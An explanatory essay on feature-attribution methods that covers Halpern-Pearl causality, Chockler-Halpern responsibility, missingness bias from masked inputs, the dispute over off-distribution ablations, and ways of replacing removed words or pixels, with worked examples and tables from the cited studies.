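The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the but-for test by applying it to changed circumstances. In the first prompt, the answer would depend on A if B were absent, so their original definition counts A as a cause, and counts B as one for the same reason. The definition limits which changes are allowed, because otherwise almost anything would count as a cause.

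Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, tightened these limits. Under the modified definition, a set of facts is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. If the facts had been different, the outcome would not have occurred, possibly while some other facts are held as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

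In the first prompt, the answer changes only if both sentences are removed, so the pair is the cause and each sentence is only part of it. In the second, each sentence is a cause by itself. This definition therefore distinguishes two prompts whose sentences have the same Shapley values.

Halpern illustrates preemption with an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock arrives first. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. There is no similar fact we can hold fixed to make Billy's throw a cause. To apply this to a model with a backup source B, a researcher would need to know that the model didn't use B and hold that fixed, which again requires looking inside the model.

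Whether something counts as a cause also depends on how we describe the case. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a forest, and either alone would have burned it down. Each is only part of a cause, but if the description also includes whether the lightning, the match or both started the fire, each becomes a full cause. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that a definition is useful.

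*Responsibility* turns these yes-or-no verdicts into a number. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines it as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on the cause. Something that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins a vote 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive and has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before a supporter's vote is decisive, so each vote has responsibility 1/6.

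To apply this to the prompts, we need a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the probability of the right answer is above 0.5. In the first prompt, each sentence has responsibility 1/2, because removing it changes the outcome only after the other has been removed. In the second prompt, each has responsibility 1. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0, and by the same reasoning a source that the model used would get 1/2 and an unused backup 0. Responsibility measures how close a feature came to being decisive and ignores the size of the effect, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.49 counts the same as a fall to 0.10.

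*Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification* (Bertossi, 2020) applies responsibility to classifiers. In one example, a decision tree classifies a sunny day with normal humidity and weak wind as suitable for tennis. Changing the humidity to high reverses the decision, so humidity has responsibility 1. Changing only the outlook to rain, or only the wind to strong, does not change the decision, but making both changes reverses it. Outlook and wind therefore each have responsibility 1/2, although their leave-one-out effects are 0.

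### The cost of testing combinations

An input with *n* features has 2ⁿ subsets, or about 10⁶⁰ for a prompt with 200 passages. Testing only pairs of passages would take 19,900 runs, but if a fact appears in three passages, removing any two of them still changes nothing. Testing every group of three would take another 1.3 million runs.

Researchers can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, but Wang and colleagues note that a small sample gives poor results and a large one takes a lot of computation for long prompts. Faster ways of computing leave-one-out effects, such as the one in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026), don't solve the problem, because an effect of zero is just as misleading when it is computed quickly.

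Testing combinations also means removing more of the input at once. Leave-one-out on a prompt with 200 passages always keeps 199 of them. The Shapley value instead averages a passage's effect over every order in which the passages could be added. On average, half of the other passages come before it, so the Shapley value relies heavily on prompts with large parts missing, including some with almost nothing left.

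Removing more of an input usually makes it less natural, as with LIME's half-grey photographs. A test for redundancy, which removes several parts at once, therefore tends to rely on less natural inputs than leave-one-out does. Sometimes, though, a larger removal produces a more natural input. Deleting "slow" from "a slow but wonderful film" leaves "a but wonderful film", while deleting "slow but" leaves "a wonderful film".

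## How do models behave on inputs with parts missing?

Removing part of an input can systematically shift a model's predictions because of the marks the removal leaves, such as a black square or a gap in a sentence, rather than because of the lost content. This shift is called *missingness bias*.

### Photographs with black patches

Jain, Salman and colleagues introduced the term "missingness bias" in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, and divided each into 196 squares of 16×16 pixels. They blacked out more and more squares and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. On the intact photographs, the predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes. With half of the squares blacked out at random, many predictions fell into a few classes unrelated to the pictures, such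 as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Even with a quarter of the image blacked out, the predictions had little to do with the original ones.

The predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least important squares first, so lost content is unlikely to be the main reason. They ranked the squares roughly, by how sensitive a ResNet-50's output was to each pixel. Other fillers, including the average colour and random colours, gave similar results. Blurring the squares had a weaker effect, but a blurred picture is often still recognisable. The bias appeared with every size of square they tried, though it was weaker with very large ones.

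They then tested what this does to explanations. They ran LIME on the same photographs with eight filler colours and compared the top-ranked squares for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet-50, the rankings agreed little more than random rankings would. (Two random selections of 20 squares out of 196 have about two squares in common.)

A common way to check an explanation is to remove its top-ranked squares and see how often the prediction changes. A good explanation should change it sooner than a random one. Jain and colleagues compared four rankings:

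- LIME's ranking for the network under test
- LIME's ranking for an identical network trained from a different random start
- LIME's ranking for a different kind of network
- a random ranking

All four changed the ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate, so the check could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. This doesn't prove that LIME's ranking was worthless, because the check also blacks out squares and so has the same bias.

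Most of these results concern images with dozens of squares missing. Leave-one-out hides only one of 196 squares, so this bias probably affects it much less than it affects LIME, which hides about half of them.

### Questions cut down to a word or two

With text, by contrast, a model may hardly react when its input stops making sense. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word of a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. In one example, the passage says that the inventor Nikola Tesla spent John Jacob Astor's money on experiments in Colorado Springs, and the question asks what he spent it on. Feng and colleagues cut the question to the single word "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

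They did this for three tasks: answering questions about a passage, answering questions about an image, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They shortened only the question or the second sentence, and left the passage, image or first sentence intact. The shortened questions averaged 2.3 words in both question-answering tasks, and the shortened second sentences averaged 1.5. The method was designed to keep the models' answers the same, but people often could no longer answer.

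| Task | People's score on the full text | People's score on the shortened text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 81 | 32 |
| Questions about an image | 76 | 41 |
| Second sentence follows from the first | 76 | 28 |
| Second sentence contradicts the first | 76 | 61 |
| Neither | 55 | 53 |

When Feng and colleagues showed people these texts next to others shortened at random, people chose between them almost evenly.

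This affects leave-one-out directly. In one passage, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. Without the word "Broncos", the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" no longer identifies a team. The model still answered Stanford, and its confidence in where the answer starts rose from 0.90 to 0.92. The leave-one-out effect of "Broncos" is therefore about −0.02, although the right answer depends on that word. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the model, not the method, since the model did ignore the word and the low score correctly reflects that. They think models are overconfident because nothing in their training taught them to be unsure about nonsense.

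The procedure searches for the shortest text that preserves the answer, so it finds extreme cases. It doesn't show how confident a model is on a typical question with words removed.

More recent work on patient data also found that a model can appear more certain as its predictions get worse. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) describes a test in which half of the time points in patients' records were replaced with averages. A transformer's error more than tripled, from 0.18 to 0.61, but a common estimate of its uncertainty fell from 0.030 to 0.014. This estimate measures how much the model's predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random.

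### A measure of missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant parts of a brain scan that an image classifier had correctly labelled "tumor". The classifier then labelled the scan "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, blacking out patches also shifted the predictions towards "healthy", even when they spared the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

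They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on clean and on ablated inputs. Let *p_c* be the share of clean inputs that the model assigns to class *c*, and *q_c* the share of ablated inputs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of shares:

KL = Σ *q_c* × ln(*q_c* / *p_c*)

The sum runs over all classes, and the result is zero if the shares are the same. Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 clean scans "healthy" and 50 "tumor". After the ablation, it labels 80 "healthy" and 20 "tumor". The divergence is then

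0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

Sridhar and colleagues applied the measure to eight medical datasets and averaged it over different amounts of removal. The text model was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, and the table model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* gives these figures for the unmodified models:

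| Data | Replacement for a removed feature | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Black patch | 0.118 |
| Chest X-rays | Black patch | 0.170 |
| Breast tissue images | Black patch | 0.187 |
| Exam questions (MedQA) | The string "UNKWORDS" | 0.161 |
| Exam questions (MedMCQA) | The string "UNKWORDS" | 0.189 |
| Patient records (PhysioNet) | Column average | 0.117 |
| Breast cancer measurements | Column average | 0.102 |
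| Fetal heart recordings | Column average | 0.106 |

The shifts for text and tables are about as large as those for images. For a model with two equally common classes, a divergence of 0.102 corresponds to a shift from 50–50 to about 72–28, and a divergence of 0.189 corresponds to a shift from 50–50 to about 80–20.

XGBoost can also accept blank cells, but it doesn't necessarily treat them as neutral. Leaving cells blank instead of filling them in lowered the divergence to 0.081 for the PhysioNet records, but raised it to 0.213 for the breast cancer data and 0.285 for the heart recordings.

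The measure can miss errors that cancel out. If an ablation turned 20 "healthy" labels into "tumor" and 20 "tumor" labels into "healthy", the divergence would be zero even though 40 of the 100 predictions had changed.

### When the filler has a meaning

Missingness bias can arise because the filler resembles something the model has learned to recognise. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, hid the main object in photographs and looked at a ResNet-50's mistakes. When they blacked out a prairie grouse, the network often predicted "black grouse", a related bird. Such errors make the rest of the picture seem less useful to the network than it is. Blacking out sunglasses had the opposite effect. Sunglasses are often black, so the patch still looked like sunglasses and accuracy fell less than it should have.

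Replacing missing parts of an image with a colour other than black may help on one dataset and hurt on another. When Sridhar and colleagues used the average colour instead, the divergence fell from 0.170 to 0.097 for chest X-rays but rose from 0.187 to 0.420 for breast tissue. Averages can also carry meaning in a table. If the average blood pressure in a dataset is normal, filling a gap with it makes the patient look healthy in that respect.

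### When the shape of the gap carries information

The shape of the hidden area can also affect the prediction, whatever colour fills it. Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out photographs piece by piece, in random order or starting with the most important. They used square patches in one test and irregular segments that followed the contents of the picture in another. The table gives the ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over all amounts of removal.

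| Pieces blacked out | Random order | Most important first |
|---|---|---|
| 16×16 squares | 18% | 34% |
| Irregular segments | 40% | 12% |

Removing the important parts first did more damage than removing random parts when the parts were irregular segments, as one would expect, but less damage when they were squares. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the most important squares tend to lie together, so removing them leaves a single blot. The classes that Jain and colleagues' network predicted also fit this explanation. Finer patterns may do even more damage. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), random masking sometimes caused a severe drop in accuracy on a fine grid but not on a coarser one.

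A mask's shape can also reveal what is missing, as when a black patch has the outline of a pair of sunglasses. To test this, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each object-shaped mask into four quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner. This kept the amount of filler the same but broke up the outline. It also uncovered parts of the object, which should raise accuracy, but for some classes, such as T-shirts, accuracy could fall. This suggests that the network had been using the outline.

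In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how much information such shapes can hold. They used attribution methods to find the most important pixels in small photographs from ten classes, then trained a new classifier on only the positions of those pixels. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. This is closer to an upper limit than a typical effect, because the classifier was trained on masks. The test with rearranged masks is more relevant to models trained only on ordinary photographs.

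### When the model falls back on a default

A model may also give roughly the same output for any input that is very unlike its training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studied this with eight datasets, mostly of images but one of text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards the best prediction possible without any input. For a classifier, that prediction is each class's share of the training data.

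Kang and colleagues attribute this to the way a neural network computes its output. Each layer multiplies the signal it receives by learned weights and adds learned constants. An unfamiliar input matches the weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the constants increasingly determine the output. In the networks they examined, the constants alone gave almost exactly the best guess possible without seeing the input.

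A small imbalance in the training data can then cause a large shift in the predictions. Suppose 40% of the training scans are healthy and each of three tumour types makes up 20%. A model that has fallen back completely on these frequencies gives "healthy" a probability of 40% for every scan, so it labels every scan "healthy".

Kang and colleagues tested inputs such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and drawings, but none with parts removed. They found exceptions, such as images altered deliberately to fool the network. A default also can't explain the mazes and crosswords, because ImageNet's classes are of similar size and a blind guess would barely favour any of them. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that some networks don't settle on a constant. If nothing limits the size of their output, they may continue the last trend they learned and produce extreme values. The constant may be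 more dangerous, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value.

Models that answer questions about images can have default answers too. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked several models 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One model answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Removing the X-ray doesn't change this model's answers, so the X-ray's measured influence is zero, which is accurate in this case because the model doesn't use the image.

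In other cases, the default depends on the rest of the prompt. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) found that leading models readily described images they had not been given, and that their medical descriptions leaned towards disease. The brain-scan classifier leaned towards "healthy", so the direction of a default is hard to predict. The models in *Mirage* also scored well on image questions without the images, but much worse when the prompt told them to guess. Removing an image but leaving the words "in this image" may therefore give a different result from removing both.

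A model may answer a question even when its response mentions that part of the input is missing. In a test reported in *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a blank picture replaced the real one in each of 60 questions from an Italian medical exam. The model mentioned the blank picture on 35 questions but declined to answer only 4 to 6.

### Does a shift in class frequencies prove bias?

Lost evidence can also shift the predicted classes, but Sridhar and colleagues treat any shift as missingness bias. Suppose 50 of 100 scans show a tumour, and random black patches completely hide 20 of the tumours. An ideal reader who knows that the patches are random sees 30 tumours and labels the other 70 scans "healthy", because 50 of them are. The labels shift from 50–50 to 70–30, a divergence of 0.082, even though the reader chose the best label for every scan. The brain-scan classifier's divergence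 was 0.118.

The reader's average probability of "healthy" does not shift as the labels do. The probability is 0 for each of the 30 scans with a visible tumour and 50/70, or about 71%, for each of the other 70, so the average over all 100 is still 50%. The average stays the same for any ideal reader, because hiding evidence at random can't change how common a disease is. A change in the average probability is therefore better evidence of a distortion than a change in how many scans get each label, but it doesn't identify the cause. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that models' probabilities are systematically unreliable on the altered inputs that explanation methods use.

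Lost evidence does not easily explain some of the results above. The visible half of the flatworm gave no evidence for a crossword puzzle, and the scan whose prediction changed to "healthy" still showed the tumour. Jain and colleagues also tested a different kind of network that could skip the missing squares, and its predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes. The remaining squares therefore held enough information for a sensible guess, at least for that network.

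Balasubramanian and Feizi ran a more direct test by hiding the same content in two ways, with black filler and with a method that makes the ResNet-50 process only the visible regions. They measured the entropy of the predicted classes, which is higher when the predictions are spread more evenly. The figures are averages over all amounts of removal.

| Pieces removed | Black filler | Visible regions only |
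|---|---|---|
| 16×16 squares, random order | 2.57 | 5.65 |
| Irregular segments, random order | 4.99 | 5.70 |
| Irregular segments, most important first | 2.22 | 2.57 |

When random squares were removed, the predictions became concentrated in fewer classes only under the black filler, so that shift was almost entirely missingness bias. When the most important segments were removed first, this happened under both methods, so most of the shift must have come from losing the main object. A researcher who looked only at the class frequencies under black filler could not have told the two cases apart.

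## Is an effect measured on an unnatural input an error?

When a classifier fails on photographs full of black squares, the failure is real, but researchers disagree about whether it shows how much the missing pixels mattered.

### One drop, two possible causes

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made the best-known objection in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, accuracy reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held a lot of usable information, and they concluded that a sharp drop in accuracy "might" come from the shift in distribution rather than the loss of information.

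Later papers often leave out the "might". *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) credits the experiment with showing that the drop conflates importance with distribution shift. Sarpong and Commey go further, writing that off-distribution behaviour can entirely explain an attribution method's apparent success. The figures don't support claims this strong. The fall of 76 points can't be split into 13 points due to lost information and 63 due to unnatural inputs, because the two parts come from different networks. The retrained networks may have learned to use patterns that the original ignored, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not the same model.

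Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply that the effect on a single trained model is unambiguous, because the researcher replaced some features and this changed the output. Asking what the model would have predicted if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

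An artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues built to support retraining illustrates this reply. Only four of its 16 features carry information about the label, but all 16 share a strong noise term. When Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features, a linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none. They treat the first result as wrongly indicating that the 12 features matter. But a linear model fitted to such data generally gives weight to those features too, because they help it estimate the noise and subtract it. Replacing them with a constant disrupts this correction, so noise affects the model's output again. The original model did use the 12 features, even though another model can do without them.

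The reply still leaves one ambiguity, because a replacement both removes something and adds something. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a hypothetical classifier that tends to label any image with many black pixels "dog". Suppose a black patch covers a dog's face, and that losing the face lowers the score for "dog" by 0.5 while the patch raises it by 0.4. The leave-one-out effect is then 0.1. The edit as a whole caused that change, but 0.1 greatly understates how much the model relied on the face.

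A researcher can investigate this without a second model by trying other fillers or by removing something else of the same size. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) uses the second method on a network's weights instead of its inputs. It compares deletions of equal size so that any general disruption to the network cancels out, and uses random deletions to check that disruption alone does not produce the result. With images, the disruption may not cancel completely, because scattered black squares can disturb a classifier more than the same number of squares close together.

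### The argument from people's expectations

Hase and colleagues also want to avoid off-distribution inputs, but for a different reason. They argue that the resulting explanations are *socially misaligned*, meaning that they convey a different kind of information from what people expect.

The term comes from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which examines text classifiers made of two parts. The first part selects some of the words, and the second chooses a label after seeing only those words. The selected words are therefore an accurate record of what the second part received. However, the first part could choose a label itself and pass it on in code, for example by selecting words near the start of the text for one label and near the end for another. On a dataset of news articles, Jacovi and Goldberg could predict the classifier's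 label from the positions of the selected words alone 35–42% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. This doesn't prove that the second part used such a code, but nothing in the design prevents it. A reader who assumed that the meaning of the words decided the label could be wrong, even though the record is accurate.

Hase and colleagues' argument about removed features has four premises:

1. People expect an attribution score to reflect how the model learned to treat a feature as evidence.
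2. People do not expect the score to depend on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, or on technical choices by its designers.
3. When an input is unlike the training data, the seed and those choices influence the output, because the model had no data from which to learn a response.
4. Ablated inputs are generally unlike the training data.

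They conclude that scores from ablated inputs are misaligned to the extent that the seed and the design affect them.

Their example uses BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary, and then explains each prediction by replacing the word with MASK, a special token that stands for a hidden word. The word was the whole input, so the model always receives MASK alone. The dictionary has no entry for MASK, so the model was never trained on which label to give it. The table gives invented probabilities of "positive" for two training runs that differ only in their seed.

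| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| "wonderful" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "pleasant" | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MASK | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out effect of "wonderful" | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Leave-one-out effect of "pleasant" | 0.40 | 0.05 |

For each word, the two models give the same output, but the word's effect differs by 0.35 between them. The difference between the two words' effects is still 0.08 in both models, because the output for MASK cancels out. In this example, only the size of the effects is arbitrary, and the words can still be compared. With longer texts, each removal leaves a different ablated input, so the arbitrary part may not cancel.

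Whether MASK is unfamiliar to BERT depends on which training data we count. BERT's original training consisted largely of guessing hidden words, so MASK appeared in it very often. Hase and colleagues, however, count an input as off-distribution if it doesn't come from the data used to adapt the model to its task. BERT's response to MASK therefore reflects some learning about hidden words from its original training, but none of the examples used to adapt it as a classifier showed which sentiment to assign to text containing MASK.

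The evidence that seeds and design determine the response to unfamiliar inputs is mixed. Kang and colleagues found that outputs on such inputs often drift towards the class frequencies in the training data, which the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues trained ten BERT models per dataset with different seeds, and ten more that were also trained on texts with random words removed. They used a random search to find the words whose removal lowered a model's confidence the most. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing these words lowered confidence by an average of 56 points in the ordinary models and 32 points in the models also trained on shortened texts. The measured effect therefore depends heavily on whether the model was trained on texts with words removed, but this doesn't show that the seed is responsible.

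Their margins of error are a more direct clue, because they include the variation between seeds. When LIME chose the words to remove, the margin was smaller on all five datasets in their main comparison for the models trained on ablated texts. On one dataset it fell from 4.84 to 2.18 points. When they kept only the words LIME chose, the margin was smaller on just three of the five. The margins also include variation between test examples, so they cannot isolate the effect of the seed.

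The premise that people don't expect scores to depend on the seed is too broad. Hase and colleagues themselves note that the seed also affects predictions on ordinary inputs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out that two equally accurate models can have contradictory attributions for the same input. If one training run produces a model that relies on "wonderful" and another produces one that relies on "film", accurate explanations of the two must differ. The objection works better if it is narrowed to the claim that the seed should not change a score merely by changing the output on an input the model would never otherwise receive.

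Hase and colleagues have in mind a typical person who has heard that these scores identify the features "important" to a decision, though they offer no survey of what people expect. An engineer who knows that a score is the fall in probability when a grey square covers part of a picture does not expect this, so the score will not mislead them. A more precise description can therefore remove the misalignment without any change to the model or the test. It is less helpful to a rejected loan applicant, who probably wants to know why the bank turned them down, not how its program responds to a grey square or a blank.

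### Accurate predictions do not determine influence

The word classifier has an arbitrary output on one artificial token. *Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) shows that ordinary features can have the same problem. In its example, a lender's data contain young people with low incomes and older people with high incomes. A classifier can separate good from bad credit risks by income, age or a mixture of the two, and its predictions on these data will be nearly the same whichever it uses.

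In a simplified version, half of the applicants are young with low incomes and the other half are older with high incomes. The lender wants to approve the older, richer half. Four rules do this perfectly and differ only in how they treat combinations that never occur in the data.

Sen and colleagues measure influence as Datta and colleagues did in their census test, by the probability that redrawing a feature changes the decision. For a model *h* and a feature *i*, this is

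ι*ᵢ*(*h*) = P(*h*(*X*) ≠ *h*(*X* with *i* redrawn))

| Approve if | Young, high income | Older, low income | Influence of income | Influence of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income is high | Approve | Reject | 1/2 | 0 |
| Applicant is older | Reject | Approve | 0 | 1/2 |
| Either is true | Approve | Approve | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Both are true | Reject | Reject | 1/4 | 1/4 |

If a model's rule uses income, redrawing an applicant's income gives the other value half of the time, and the decision then always changes. The influence of income is therefore 1/2. It is 0 for the model that uses age, because redrawing income never changes that model's decision. Yet the two models agree on every real applicant.

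Sen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It applies to any region of the input space that real inputs fall in with probability at most ε. Redrawing a feature moves an input from outside this region to inside it with some probability γ. For any model, there is another that agrees with it on all but a share ε of real inputs and gives the feature an influence of at least γ/2. There is also one that agrees with it as closely and gives the feature an influence of at most 1 − γ/2.

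The proof leaves the model's outputs unchanged outside the region and sets each output inside it by a coin toss. When a redraw moves an input into the region, the new output differs from the old one with probability 1/2. The average influence over all possible results of the tosses is therefore at least γ/2, so at least one of the resulting models has an influence of at least γ/2. The upper limit follows in the same way.

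In the lender example, the region contains the two combinations that never occur. Real inputs never fall in it, so ε = 0, and redrawing income produces an input in it half of the time, so γ = 1/2. The theorem then guarantees that income's influence is at least 1/4 in one model and at most 3/4 in another. A single model with an influence of 1/2 would satisfy both conditions, so the theorem is weaker than the example, in which the influence ranges from 0 to 1/2.

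A second theorem gives a condition under which two models must have similar influences. If models *h* and *h*′ disagree on a share ε₁ of real inputs and a share ε₂ of inputs with the feature redrawn, then

|ι*ᵢ*(*h*) − ι*ᵢ*(*h*′)| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂

For yes-or-no decisions, the bound holds because a redraw can change one model's decision but not the other's only if the models disagree before or after it. The income rule and the age rule never disagree on real applicants, so ε₁ = 0. After income is redrawn, half of the records pair a young applicant with a high income or an older applicant with a low one. The rules disagree on all of these, so ε₂ = 1/2. The difference in influence is also 1/2, the most that the bound allows.

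The problem disappears when a feature is independent of all the others. Redrawing it then produces inputs with the same distribution as the real ones, so ε₂ equals ε₁, and two models that disagree on 1% of real cases can differ by at most 0.02 in the feature's influence. The more strongly a feature depends on the others, the less the models' agreement on real data may reveal about its influence.

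### Should models that agree on real data get the same explanation?

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue that two models that behave identically on real data have the same biases, even if their formulas differ. Frye and colleagues describe testing such models on impossible records as a garbage-in-garbage-out problem, because the models may behave wildly outside the domain they were trained on.

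Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether people earn over $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the sex entry. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the Shapley value of sex under independent replacement fell to zero. Frye and colleagues regard this as a failure, because the network still treats men and women much as before. But a score of zero for the sex entry can be accurate even if the network treats men and women unequally, as with Datta and colleagues' classifiers, which never received gender.

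Their experiment with outlier detection is harder to dismiss, because the right explanation is known. Each record has 20 features, all noisy readings of a single hidden value that is either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite value. A detector learned to identify the outliers with 100% accuracy, and a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Shapley values computed with independent replacement failed to rank those five highest for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when there was more.

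Frye and colleagues attribute these errors to uncontrolled behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but the detector may have been working properly. Combining half of a normal record whose hidden value is 0 with half of one whose hidden value is 1 produces a record that contradicts itself, and a good detector should flag it. On this reading, the detector responded sensibly to anomalies that the replacement rule had introduced, but the explanation was supposed to locate anomalies in the original records.

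Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish two standards for attribution methods. Under the weaker one, a method must give two models the same scores if they agree on every possible input. All removal-based methods meet this standard. Under the stronger one, which Lin and colleagues call perhaps reasonable, the scores must be the same if the models agree on all realistic inputs. They prove that a method meets the stronger standard if its replacements always produce realistic inputs. The more often the replacements produce inputs outside the region where two models agree, the more the models' scores can differ.

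### Why an unnatural test can be the right one

Under the stronger standard, the lender's income rule and age rule must get the same explanation, even though the difference between them can matter a lot. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a city where 10% of applicants are young people with high incomes. The income rule would approve all of them, and the age rule would reject them all. The lender can't tell from its past records which will happen, because the two rules agree on every one. It can find out by testing the model on a single record altered to describe a young applicant with a high income.

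The difference may also matter in law, as it did for the moving company, because a lender may be able to justify using income but not age. Sen and colleagues compare the altered records to laboratory mice with altered genes. Such mice may be unlike any in the wild, but biologists use them to separate the effect of one gene from the effects of everything that usually accompanies it, which they can't do with ordinary mice. On this view, the test needs unnatural inputs because the two features always occur together in natural ones. If the results are troubling, the fault lies with the training, which allowed the model to use either feature, and not with the test that revealed which one it used.

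Under a recent definition of faithfulness by Madsen and colleagues, an explanation must correctly predict the effects of changes to the input, and the model's training must have covered changes of that kind. They argue that otherwise the effect reflects extrapolation, not the feature's actual role. No training record combined youth with a high income, so by this definition changing income alone is not a valid test of the lender's model. The training requirement protects users from arbitrary outputs, but it also rules out the test that distinguishes the income rule from the age rule.

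In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues give a practical reason for breaking correlations between features. They trained a model to predict which borrowers on a lending site would default, and imagined applicants trying to improve their chances. Each applicant changed up to ten features to their average values, in the order given by the features' Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much more when this order was based on independent replacement than when it took correlations into account. But the test favoured independent replacement, because the model's log-odds were a weighted sum of the features. For such a model, the Shapley value under independent replacement is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. A weighted sum also behaves predictably on strange records, which a neural network may not.

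The main limit on the case for unnatural tests is that one altered record shows only how the model treats that record. The simplified lender has only two unfamiliar combinations, so testing both reveals everything about a rule. With exact ages, exact incomes and a dozen other entries, there are too many unfamiliar records to test them all, and a neural network could rely on income for some and age for others. Supporting the claim that the model "uses income" therefore requires testing many altered records, preferably similar to those the model might receive later.

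The argument is also stronger for some ablations than for others. A young person with a high income may well apply for a loan, but hardly anyone will ask a classifier to identify a photograph with half of its squares blacked out, except to explain the classifier. Its response to that image therefore has little bearing on how it will perform when conditions change.

A developer can also build a model to behave differently on ablated inputs than on real ones, which makes these explanations unreliable as audits.

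### What the model does and what it learned to rely on

Much of the dispute comes from treating two questions as one. The first is what the model does on a given input, and running the model gives a definite answer, however strange the input is. The word classifier does give MASK a probability of 0.50 or 0.85, and that measurement is correct regardless of how the classifier was trained.

Answering "What did it learn to rely on?" also requires evidence that training shaped the model's response to the ablated input. Retraining the model with other seeds partly tests this. If the output for MASK varies widely between runs, the size of the leave-one-out effect depends more on chance than on the dictionary. A stable output is weaker evidence that the response was learned, because every run shares the same design and may have the same built-in tendency.

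The lender's records support a rule based on income and a rule based on age equally, so something other than the data, such as the starting weights or a bias in the training method, must have led the model to one and not the other. An explanation that reflected only what the model learned from the data could not show which rule the model uses. To find out, the lender must either inspect the inside of the model or run it on applicants unlike any in its records.

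## What can be put in place of the removed input?

A lender can replace one applicant's income with another's and still have a loan application to test the model on. Words and pixels have no such obvious substitutes. Researchers have tried deleting them, blanking them out, blurring them, copying in material from other examples, and having a second model generate a plausible replacement. These methods remove different amounts of information, and most also add something that wasn't in the original input.

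### Deletion, blanks and mask tokens

Deleting a word can break a sentence's grammar, and this can distort the importance scores of every word in a text. In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, the researchers David Harbecke and Christoph Alt imagine a sentiment classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" positive, but deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and turns the label negative, so even "a" seems important. In a negative review, the label stays negative whichever word is deleted, so no word seems important.

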